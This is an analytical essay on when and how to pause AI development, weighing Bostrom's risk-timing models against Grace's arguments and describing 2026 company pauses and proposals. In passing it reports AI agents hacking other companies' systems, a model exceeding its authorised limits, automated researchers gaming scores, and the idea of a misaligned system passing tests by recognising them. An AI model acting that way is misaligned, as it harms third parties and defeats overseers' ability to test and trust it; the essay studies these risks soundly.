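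The next table shows the stages in one of his scenarios, where AGI already exists. The last column applies his rates to a launch risk that starts at 50%.

| Safety progress | Length of stage | Fall in launch risk per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Medium | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Slow | No limit | 2% | 17% after ten years |

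Risk falls by 15 percentage points in the first 3.6 months, but by only 6 over the five years of medium progress. Bostrom assumes a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch and moderate risk aversion. On these assumptions, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the period of fast progress ends.

If AGI arrives later, researchers will already have removed some of the risk, so the best pause is usually shorter. In the scenarios below, risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives and then follows the stages in the first table.

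| AGI arrives | Risk today is 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5 years |
| In 20 years | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same pause lengths recur across Bostrom's cases because the pauses end when he assumes progress slows down. Of his 56 cases, it is best to launch as soon as AGI exists in 12 and at the end of one of the stages in 32. The highest risk worth taking depends on how fast the risk is falling. On his assumptions, it is about 20% when risk falls by 10% a year and just over 30% when it falls by 5%, so when progress suddenly slows, a risk that was too high the day before becomes acceptable. If the fast stage lasted three years instead of one, the best pause in the main case would be 3.3 years. Nobody knows how long such a stage would last, so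 the model gives a reason to pause after AGI exists but doesn't establish how long the pause should be.

#### Why hurry at all

In Bostrom's model, people can also choose how soon AGI arrives. Suppose launch risk is 50% today and AGI would otherwise take twenty years. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Waiting the twenty years and then pausing for 11 months would lower the risk to about 10%, but on his high estimate of the death rate, about two-fifths of today's population would have died by then. The reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is that reaching AGI sooner can be worthwhile even when the best launch date stays the same, because researchers can spend more of the wait working on the real system.

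Hurrying brings the windfall forward without making it larger, though. The earlier date matters to Bostrom because people are dying in the meantime. On an impersonal view with a background risk of 0.1% a year, hurrying in this example would lower the chance of a successful launch from about 88% to 74%. Someone with that view would prefer to use all twenty years before AGI, because each of those years removes 5% of the remaining risk, while a year in the last stage removes only 2%.

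If AGI existed now with a launch risk of 50%, the impersonal model with the same four stages would also recommend a much longer pause, of about 78 years. The advice to hurry and the advice to pause only briefly therefore both depend on counting only the people alive today.

The model also makes hurrying look safer than it may be. In the model, people who reach AGI early lose some years of research, but their system is otherwise no more dangerous. In a real race, companies might skip tests or choose a design that is quicker to build and harder to understand. Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI arrives, because that depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition. He thinks company leaders or governments may have more control over the pause afterwards, so the advice to slow down at the end is easier to follow than the advice to hurry.

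Waiting might also become more dangerous once AGI is close, for example if specialised AI helped more people make biological weapons. If the yearly death rate doubled when AGI arrived, the best pause in the "now" row would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months at a starting risk of 20%, stay at 1.3 years at 50%, and fall from 6.3 years to 2.6 years at 80%.

### Letting test results decide

In another version of Bostrom's model, the planner can respond to test results instead of fixing the length of the pause in advance. When AGI arrives, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is, and treats seven levels of launch risk, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%, as equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk through the same stages as before. Researchers test the system each time this work removes another fifth of the remaining risk, and the system's chance of failing equals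 its true launch risk at that moment.

If AGI exists now, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when safety work has brought the average risk down to 40%. Using Bayes' rule, the planner lowers this estimate to 24% if the system passes and raises it to 64% if it fails. The planner launches early after several passes and keeps working after several failures. The average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose true initial risk was 1%, 4.9 years for 50% and 8.9 years for 99%.

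Compared with the best fixed pause, testing can lead to a longer or a shorter wait:

- In this scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%.
- If risk falls by 10% a year in the medium stage instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. The average risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but the time saved is worth more to this planner.

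The overall benefit is small, at most 3.6% in any of Bostrom's eight scenarios. He attributes this partly to making the tests rare and weak. Only two take place in the first 1.3 years, and they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Better tests would bring a larger benefit and could also help researchers see what to fix next.

Such a rule works only if the people in charge are willing to keep waiting after a failed test, which is hard if a rival is about to launch. The tests must also be harder for a dangerous system to pass than for a safe one. If a misaligned system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, a pass would not be evidence of safety, but the planner would still lower the risk estimate from 40% to 24%.

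### Whether early tests can settle the question

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the decisive test of an alignment method comes only when an AI has the power to kill everyone, which is too late to learn from a failure. Earlier tests involve a weaker or confined system, which may behave differently once it is stronger and free to act. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a short pause just before the launch achieves little, because researchers would spend it fixing the failures they can already see.

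On the figures in Bostrom's first table, a pause of 1.3 years would reduce a 50% launch risk to 26%. If half of the original risk came from failures that never show up in confinement, the pause would reduce the total only to about 38%. If nine-tenths did, the total would fall only to just under 48%.

A long pause might not help either. Thirty more years of the same tests would leave the same gap between testing a confined system and giving it real power. More time helps only if people develop a theory that can predict how a system will behave in untested conditions. This is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares want people more intelligent than today's best researchers to do the work. Their objection is a good argument against relying on tests, but it supports a long delay only if such a theory is possible.

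A third option is to pause late but for as long as necessary. Rodriguez and Cox, writing up an interview, describe a scenario called "Plan A", in which countries pause development once AI outperforms top human experts and can extend the pause indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. Their guest thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. He would use Bostrom's windfall without assuming that it ends after about a year.

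Recent experience gives both sides some support. After its models took part in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says it is still difficult to find a model's most worrying behaviour before release. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a system can pass its tests and then behave badly in the world.

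But these failures were not fatal, so Anthropic could study them. It also found that one of the faults involved, biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models, and has some evidence that changes to training were responsible. Bostrom expects progress to happen this way, with researchers learning from real systems. Dangerous systems may not always fail in small ways first, though, because a system that was planning to seize control would have a reason to avoid small failures.

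### Automating alignment research

If AI systems speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, launch risk could rise even while researchers try to reduce it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models could give alignment research a similar boost. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported a test of this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, seeking power and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

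They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run the automated researchers and gave them small open models to improve, with 2 to 7 billion parameters each. For each kind of failure, the experiment worked as follows:

1. Four AI agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five automated researchers proposed training methods, and a monitor checked their code for rule-breaking. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
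3. They trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.
4. They shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.
5. Chen and colleagues tested the best methods on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen, on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The automated researchers improved all ten behaviours. The gains carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always to the simulated conversations. The gains varied greatly in size. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, according to Anthropic. In two later runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

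Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the automated researchers took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans. The human ideas closed 20% of the gap on deception.

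The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the automated researchers kept the best of about 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good that attempt was. A fairer reading is that machines can try far more ideas, at about $4 an hour for computing compared with $150 an hour for a person. More surprisingly, the automated researchers did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from than when they chose their own.

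The fixes may also have had side effects that the experiment could not measure well. All ten winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could detect only large losses. The automated researchers also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the winning methods came from these attempts.

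In a later trial that was closer to a real launch, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it reached an alignment score of 65%, while the released version scored 72% after all of Anthropic's alignment training. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one. However, another AI system gave the scores, and Sonnet and Opus were close in ability.

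All this supports Bostrom's assumption that advanced AI will speed up safety work, at least on problems people already know how to measure. Automated researchers can't practise on a failure nobody has noticed, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. They also expect harder failures to appear only when AI works for days at a time. The five automated researchers made about 30 attempts each in two days. If each attempt took a week, 30 attempts in a row would take seven months, however many computers they had. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where it is easier to tell what works.

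### What companies did with their pauses in 2026

Two companies stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, which gives some evidence of how developers use extra time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking on OpenAI's risk scale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave a second reason for caution, saying that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

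OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for their results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and expand its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company isolated training systems better, tightened their network controls and raised its standards for alignment. OpenAI then resumed smaller-scale work but kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place.

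In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Most of the work OpenAI describes is containment and monitoring, which companies can do quickly because they already know how. It lowers the chance that a misaligned system will do damage during training, but it doesn't show how to give a superintelligence the right aims. Two weeks would be a very short time for research whose steps have to happen in sequence.

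Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. One set of tests gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks, with tempting security systems nearby that they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement, including changes to the earliest stage of training, so the results can't show what the two-week pause achieved.

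The next model was less reassuring. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model and praised it for staying within such limits. OpenAI acted much as Bostrom's testing model recommends, stopping a launch after a bad result. But in his model, the system only becomes safer while people wait. In practice, companies keep training new models, and a new one can be less safe than its predecessor.

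### Why nobody has measured the rate

None of this evidence measures the rate of safety progress used in the timing models. The scores describe how small models behave on particular tests, and nobody knows how much launch risk changes when those scores improve. The automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception in at most two days, but nobody believes launch risk would fall that fast and almost disappear within a month.

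The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is also between two different systems, and the newer one is better at hacking. A model could attempt fewer attacks and still be more dangerous if its attempts were more likely to succeed. Even a model that behaves well in 300 independent tests could have a true rate of bad behaviour as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent could misbehave 10,000 times in a million similar tasks.

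To estimate a rate, researchers could test models of similar ability at regular intervals and compare the results with what those models did after release. Anthropic made one such comparison and found that its audits had missed serious misalignment. With many more comparisons, researchers might learn how well test scores predict harm from systems like today's. They would still have to guess how far those results apply to a superintelligence, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, most of the risk lies in that guess.

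## How slowing down could backfire

Even if extra time made superintelligence much safer, trying to gain that time could do harm. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire, from a sudden leap in capabilities when the pause ends to a ban that nobody ever lifts. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that people who worry about AI are too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. She suspects they treat any force, however small, as unstoppable, and so consider a regulation worthless if one dangerous project escapes it. People can exaggerate the risks of a pause in the same way, so it matters how large each effect would be.

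### A sudden jump at the end

The size of the jump from an overhang depends on what keeps improving during the pause. If governments halted large training runs for five years but did not restrict chip factories or AI researchers, companies would end up with more and faster chips and better training methods.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of how large the jump could be. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, five years would add 70 points, nearly three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

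Some of this progress comes from larger training runs and some from better methods. Comparing models that used similar amounts of computing power helps separate the two. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used almost the same amount to train models it released in May and December 2025, and the later one scored about 4 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out nearly two years after GPT-4 and scored 16 points higher, using about 1.6 times the computing power for training. Both pairs suggest that better methods add roughly 8 points a year, which leaves about 6 for larger runs. The scores have wide margins of error, so this division is approximate.

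The next table applies these rates to a five-year halt.

| What stops for five years | Gain during the halt | Largest jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs larger than today's | 40 points | 30 points |
| All training of better models | None | 70 points |
| All training of better models, and growth in computing power | None | 40 points |
| The same, with research on methods at a quarter of its normal pace | None | 10 points |

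The halt in the first row still lets developers apply better methods to models of today's size, so AI keeps improving and only the extra computing power builds up. A ban on all training prevents those gains while it lasts, but they build up for later unless the ban also restrains chips and research.

The jumps in the table are upper limits, because researchers often need a large model to find out whether a new method works on one, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train models.

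The strongest reply is that even the largest jump only takes AI to where it would have been without the pause, and humanity would still have had five more years to prepare. But AI would no longer improve gradually, and how much that matters depends on how people learn to make AI safe. If they learn mainly by working with each new generation of models, as Bostrom assumes, they would learn little during the pause and then go through the most dangerous stage very quickly. If they learn mainly from theory, they could make use of all five years.

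Grace includes smooth progress in her own list of reasons for going faster. Smooth progress makes it harder for one group to get far ahead of everyone else, and people make better decisions if AI doesn't surprise them. She thinks these arguments are plausible but could go either way.

Governments could also shrink the jump by lifting the limit in steps. A rise of 30 points would take a little over two years at the normal rate, which would give researchers time to study the models in between. This only works if nobody skips a step, and the company with the most unused chips would be the most tempted to.

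Bostrom also describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary computers, when no government could control them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Somebody still has to train such a model first, which takes much more computing power than running it. But a long pause that doesn't cover advances in chips and methods would become harder to maintain each year.

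### How much lead there is to spend

A slowdown that binds only some developers gives the others time to catch up. If careful developers stop, a less careful company, a rival state or a secret military project may build AGI first. Careful developers can slow down without being overtaken only while they have a lead.

The top American companies are close together. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. At a rate of 14 points a year, OpenAI's lead over the others amounts to two to four months of progress, and it is smaller than the margins of error.

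The American lead over China is longer. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. More recently, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies have less access to rented chips and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

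Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). A small leaderboard lead can still take months to make up, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. The ranking also changes quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

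No one could recall open-weight models during a pause, because anyone can download and run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October, it estimated that they were six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

The four months measure how long ago the closed models had the open models' current score. If the closed models stopped improving, the open ones would need longer than that to catch up, because gaining 8 points at 14 points a year would take about seven months. To the extent that the open models' developers have been learning from the closed models, it could take longer still, because a pause would leave them nothing new to copy. US security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale, though several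 Chinese companies deny relying on this.

#### What a few months would buy

The next table shows how far a launch risk of 50% would fall if a developer spent its whole lead on safety work once it had AGI. One column uses Bostrom's staged model, in which safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists. The other uses a steady fall of 10% a year.

| Length of pause | What it corresponds to | Risk in the staged model | Risk with a steady fall |
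|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Typical lead between top US companies | 37% | 49% |
| 7 months | Average US lead over China | 32% | 47% |
| 9 months | Recent high estimate of that lead | 31% | 46% |
| 16 months | Best pause in the main staged case | 26% | 44% |

If the staged model is right, the United States could get three-quarters of the benefit of the best pause by using its lead over China to slow down. If safety work instead progresses at a steady pace, even using the whole lead would achieve very little, and a useful pause would require the followers to join. In either case, American companies would first have to agree among themselves, since none of them has a seven-month lead over the others.

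Leaders may also never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and so should make that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She notes that Americans keep describing China as about to win, even though repeated tests have put Chinese models months behind. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Her evidence is partly a set of private conversations, but her point is sound, because a lead improves safety only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down.

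#### Whether rivals would race

Displacement also requires that the rival wants to race. Grace examines this with a simple game between two countries. In an ordinary arms race, each country can give up 1 unit to build weapons, and a country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each country is therefore better off building, whatever the other does.

With AI, building may also destroy everyone, at a cost of 10 units to each country. Grace works out what happens if the chance of this is 50%. Her payoffs give the following results for other risks:

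- Below 45%, each country should build whatever the other does.
- Between 45% and 90%, each should copy the other, so both building and both holding back are stable.
- Above 90%, neither should build, even if the other does.

These payoffs make extinction no worse than losing the race. If extinction were a loss of 100 units instead of 10, mutual restraint would become stable at a launch risk of about 8%. Two governments that both put the risk at 20% would then have no reason to race, as long as each trusted the other to hold back. But if one of them put the risk at 2%, it would build, and the other would have reason to follow. A slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether rival leaders agree about the danger.

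Grace adds that people often overlook what the rival could do. If only China is keeping the United States from slowing down, then China is in a good position to propose that both slow down. She also points out that many countries have held back from altering human genes without any agreement, although altering them might have made those countries more competitive. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because altering embryos would take decades to give a country an advantage, while a country could use better AI for hacking within a week of having it.

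A slowdown can also displace work within a country. One reader of Grace's essay worried that public pressure would bind companies that talk openly about AGI and employ safety teams, while others carried on by saying they only build useful tools. Bostrom thinks a moratorium with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military. The public would see less of it, and the people in charge might care more about destructive uses and be less competent at alignment. Leaving out the exemption would prevent this, but governments would then have to trust each other not to run secret projects.

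### The power to enforce a ban

Preventing secret projects takes inspectors, access to data centres and penalties for cheating. Bostrom worries that these powers could push the world in a totalitarian direction. The danger would probably grow over time. At first, inspectors could focus on a few huge data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. As chips and methods improved, smaller sites could do the same work, so inspectors would have to monitor more of them.

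The trend is already visible in Epoch AI's figures. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 had in 2023, and was trained with a little over a quarter as much computing power. A ban lasting decades might therefore have to cover computers in universities, offices and eventually homes, or restrict what researchers may study and publish.

American controls on chip exports show on a small scale how such rules spread. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented them from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has since tightened the rules on renting too. Each gap gave officials a reason to watch more people, though this is still a long way from tyranny.

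In the timing model for an impersonal view, with a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait was 38 years, with a 95% chance of success. If policing the pause added a 0.4% chance each year of a permanent worldwide tyranny, the best wait would fall to about 23 years and the chance of success to 85%. That is a serious loss, but still much better than the 50% chance from launching at once. An immediate launch would become the better choice only if enforcement carried a risk of about 10% a year. If safety work cut launch risk by only 2% a year, that threshold would be about 2%.

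This calculation assumes that the danger from enforcement ends with the pause. A surveillance system might outlast the pause, and a government that had one might later use it to control superintelligence. But rushing can also lead to tyranny, if a small group gets hold of the first superintelligence when nobody can stop it. A fair comparison has to count the risk of lasting authoritarian rule from both pausing and rushing, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

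Grace thinks a slowdown needs far less force than people imagine. Companies could agree on when to stop, journals could hold back dangerous details, and funders could move money to safer research. Ordinary disapproval is powerful too. She notes that even people who prefer Victorian clothes rarely wear them in the street. But informal pressure works best when one exception does little harm. It might slow AI by years, and a single developer who ignored it could still build the system the others had refused to build.

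### Pauses that never end

A pause could also last too long. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban, or that governments might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

He compares the problem to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates every time. Each time a launch date arrives, people think "not today". The launch might keep being postponed even if nobody changed their mind. If those in power are usually healthy enough to prefer waiting decades, others will have replaced them by then, and the new cohort may have its own reasons to wait.

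His timing model suggests that having young people in charge wouldn't by itself cause endless delay. In the main example for people alive today, someone with 60 years left to live should want to launch once the risk has fallen to 13%, which takes about 13 years. If an equally young person is in charge by then, her threshold is also 13%, so she should launch. The delay becomes endless only if the threshold keeps falling too. Better medicine could have that effect, because people who expect to live longer can wait longer for the risk to fall. Politics could also have that effect, if every leader would take the blame for a failed launch but a successor would get the benefits of a successful one.

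Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that could decide on its own when to build AGI.

Grace finds the fear of a permanent halt so wild that she doubts she has understood it, and she calls delay "probably finite by default". She doesn't argue the point at length, but we can use her list of technologies that people held back for safety or ethical reasons as a rough test of that claim.

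| Technology | Restriction | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Researchers agreed to a moratorium in the 1970s | Work resumed under guidelines that ruled out some experiments |
| Vaccines against strep A bacteria | US regulators banned human trials in the 1970s | Trials became legal again in the 2000s |
| Cloning and genetic alteration of humans | Laws and strong disapproval in many countries | Very little work; China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes |
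| Nuclear power | Safety rules and public opposition | Continued, but grew much more slowly than it could have |

The moratorium on recombinant DNA ended soon after scientists agreed on what would make the work safe enough. The ban on strep A trials lasted about three decades, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Human cloning is the closest to being abandoned, mainly because people find it wrong, an objection that no safety test can settle. These cases suggest that a pause is more likely to end if it begins with a technical question that research can answer, and more likely to last if people come to see the technology itself as shameful.

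Grace chose her examples to show that restraint is common, not to measure how long it lasts, and a few decades of restraint are weak evidence about "forever". A simple calculation supports her over longer periods. If a pause had a 1% chance of ending each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand years. A truly permanent halt needs something that keeps the chance of ending close to zero, such as a world government that nobody can remove. However, a pause of a century would be permanent for most people alive today, because they would die before it ended.

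People who accept the necessity claim have the most to lose from a permanent halt. Suppose someone thinks a future without superintelligence is worth nothing, and uses the same background risk and rate of safety progress as before. If launch risk starts at 50%, they should still prefer the best pause to an immediate launch unless the pause has more than a 48% chance of becoming permanent. If launch risk starts at 10%, the benefit of pausing is much smaller, and the limit is only 7%. That lower limit rises to 14% for someone who thinks unaided humans could achieve about half of what is possible. So the risk of a pause becoming permanent is a good objection mainly for people who already think launching is fairly safe.

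### The wrong moment

A pause can come too early. If nothing seems to happen during it, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. At the rates Bostrom uses, a year of safety work before AGI exists would reduce a launch risk of 50% to 47.5%, while the first year of work after AGI exists would reduce it to about 28%. If the public will accept only one year of delay, using that year now would be a mistake.

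But slowing down once may not use up the political will to do it again. Grace argues that a single year's delay could give people time to change their minds and accept a longer one, as many changed their minds about the coronavirus in February 2020. It would also give relations between countries time to improve. The companies' pauses in the summer of 2026 fit her view slightly better, since OpenAI held back a later model that autumn after it failed internal tests. That shows only that one company was willing to stop more than once, and voters may be less patient.

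A failed campaign could also do damage. If calls for a pause go unheeded and no disaster follows, the public may ignore later warnings. AI companies might unite against their critics and give their safety researchers less money and influence. Some opponents of AI might turn to violence, which would make calm discussion nearly impossible. Bostrom accepts that campaigns could also help, for instance if governments paid for more safety research as a milder alternative to a pause. Whether campaigns would do more harm than good is a political question, and neither he nor Grace has tried to measure the balance.

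Bostrom and Grace disagree more directly about clumsy regulation. Bostrom fears rules that produce paperwork and slow down useful products without addressing the real dangers. Grace replies that regulators don't need to understand a field well to slow it down, since ignorant ones do it by accident all the time. She is probably right about that, but a delay without safety progress has no value in any of the timing models, and paperwork would take some of the extra time away from alignment work.

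A pause would also prolong the dangers of AI that already exists. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with the best closed models have a head start of six or seven months over attackers using open ones. If the closed models stopped improving while the open ones kept improving, that head start would gradually disappear.

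This is a good argument against a pause that leaves out open-weight developers, but a weaker one against a pause that covers everybody, because better models would help attackers as well as defenders. A pause on training also needn't stop anyone from using existing models to find and repair weak points, and it would give organisations that are slow to install updates more time to catch up.

### What depends on the design

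Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, and each has different weaknesses.

| Who pauses | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, until a rival catches up | Needs no enforcement and ends by itself | Lasts only months |
| One country, by order of its government | Can last longer | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| Many countries, by agreement | Leaves fewer places for the work to go | Secret projects, lasting surveillance or a permanent ban |

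Overhang depends almost entirely on what the pause covers and how it ends. In the example of the five-year halt, the jump ranged from 10 to 70 points. Displacement depends on who takes part. The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on whether the rules specify what would end it and who decides. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI. In theory, he would prefer a rule that allows AGI once it meets safety standards, but he doubts anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

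Improving one part of a ban's design can make another part worse. Restricting chips and research reduces the overhang but requires policing many more people. If every country is included, reckless developers can't move elsewhere, but development also can't continue anywhere if the ban lasts too long. A fixed end date makes a permanent ban less likely, but it gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and may come before the safety work is finished.

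These conflicts are least severe for a short pause that starts late. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when they got close to building dangerous systems, both sides could suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. Little overhang would build up in a few months, and the inspectors wouldn't need to enter anyone's home. But this would be enough only if a few months of work on a real AGI made it much safer. If alignment takes decades, a pause would also have to restrict chips and research, and enforcing it would be more dangerous.

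The design of a pause makes less difference to the political reaction. Any serious pause would cost investors money and might cause a recession, so opponents would fight it however carefully it was written. It would also draw attention to how much power AI could bring, which might persuade some governments to try harder to get AI first.

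## What current proposals would slow, for how long, and who decides

Most people who called for slower AI in 2026 asked for much less delay than the timing models recommend, and some asked only for the means to slow down later. In July, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want those tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

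Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A company gives up little by endorsing it, because nobody has to slow down yet. But rivals are unlikely to keep to a pause unless each can check on the others, so the tools for doing that matter. OpenAI has also proposed an international organisation that could slow development when safety work needs to catch up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).

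### An extra year or two

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked for an actual slowdown because AI was speeding up its own development and, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

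He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In Bostrom's models, a year or two of delay greatly reduces the risk only if studying advanced AI systems brings a burst of safety progress. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls steadily by 10% a year, it is still about 40% after two years, compared with about 25% in his staged model, where safety progress is fastest just after AGI exists. Amodei has given a reason to expect such a burst, but nobody has measured one.

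An Anthropic co-founder wants companies to pace AI development by taking enough time to make each model safe, without halting training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outside evaluators with the same access as an employee would confirm that they have done so. He also wants democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In the meantime, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China.

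On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. It would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two further rules that would slow development directly:

- For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help build later frontier models, except for safety work. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
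- The agency could block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

Anthropic has started with two smaller delays. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research. It has also moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

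Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies the 14 days by six, his optimistic guess at how many more generations of models it would take for AI to escape control. He considers the resulting 84 days hopelessly inadequate. Under the law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The law, unlike Anthropic's own rule, could therefore provide roughly the time Amodei asks for.

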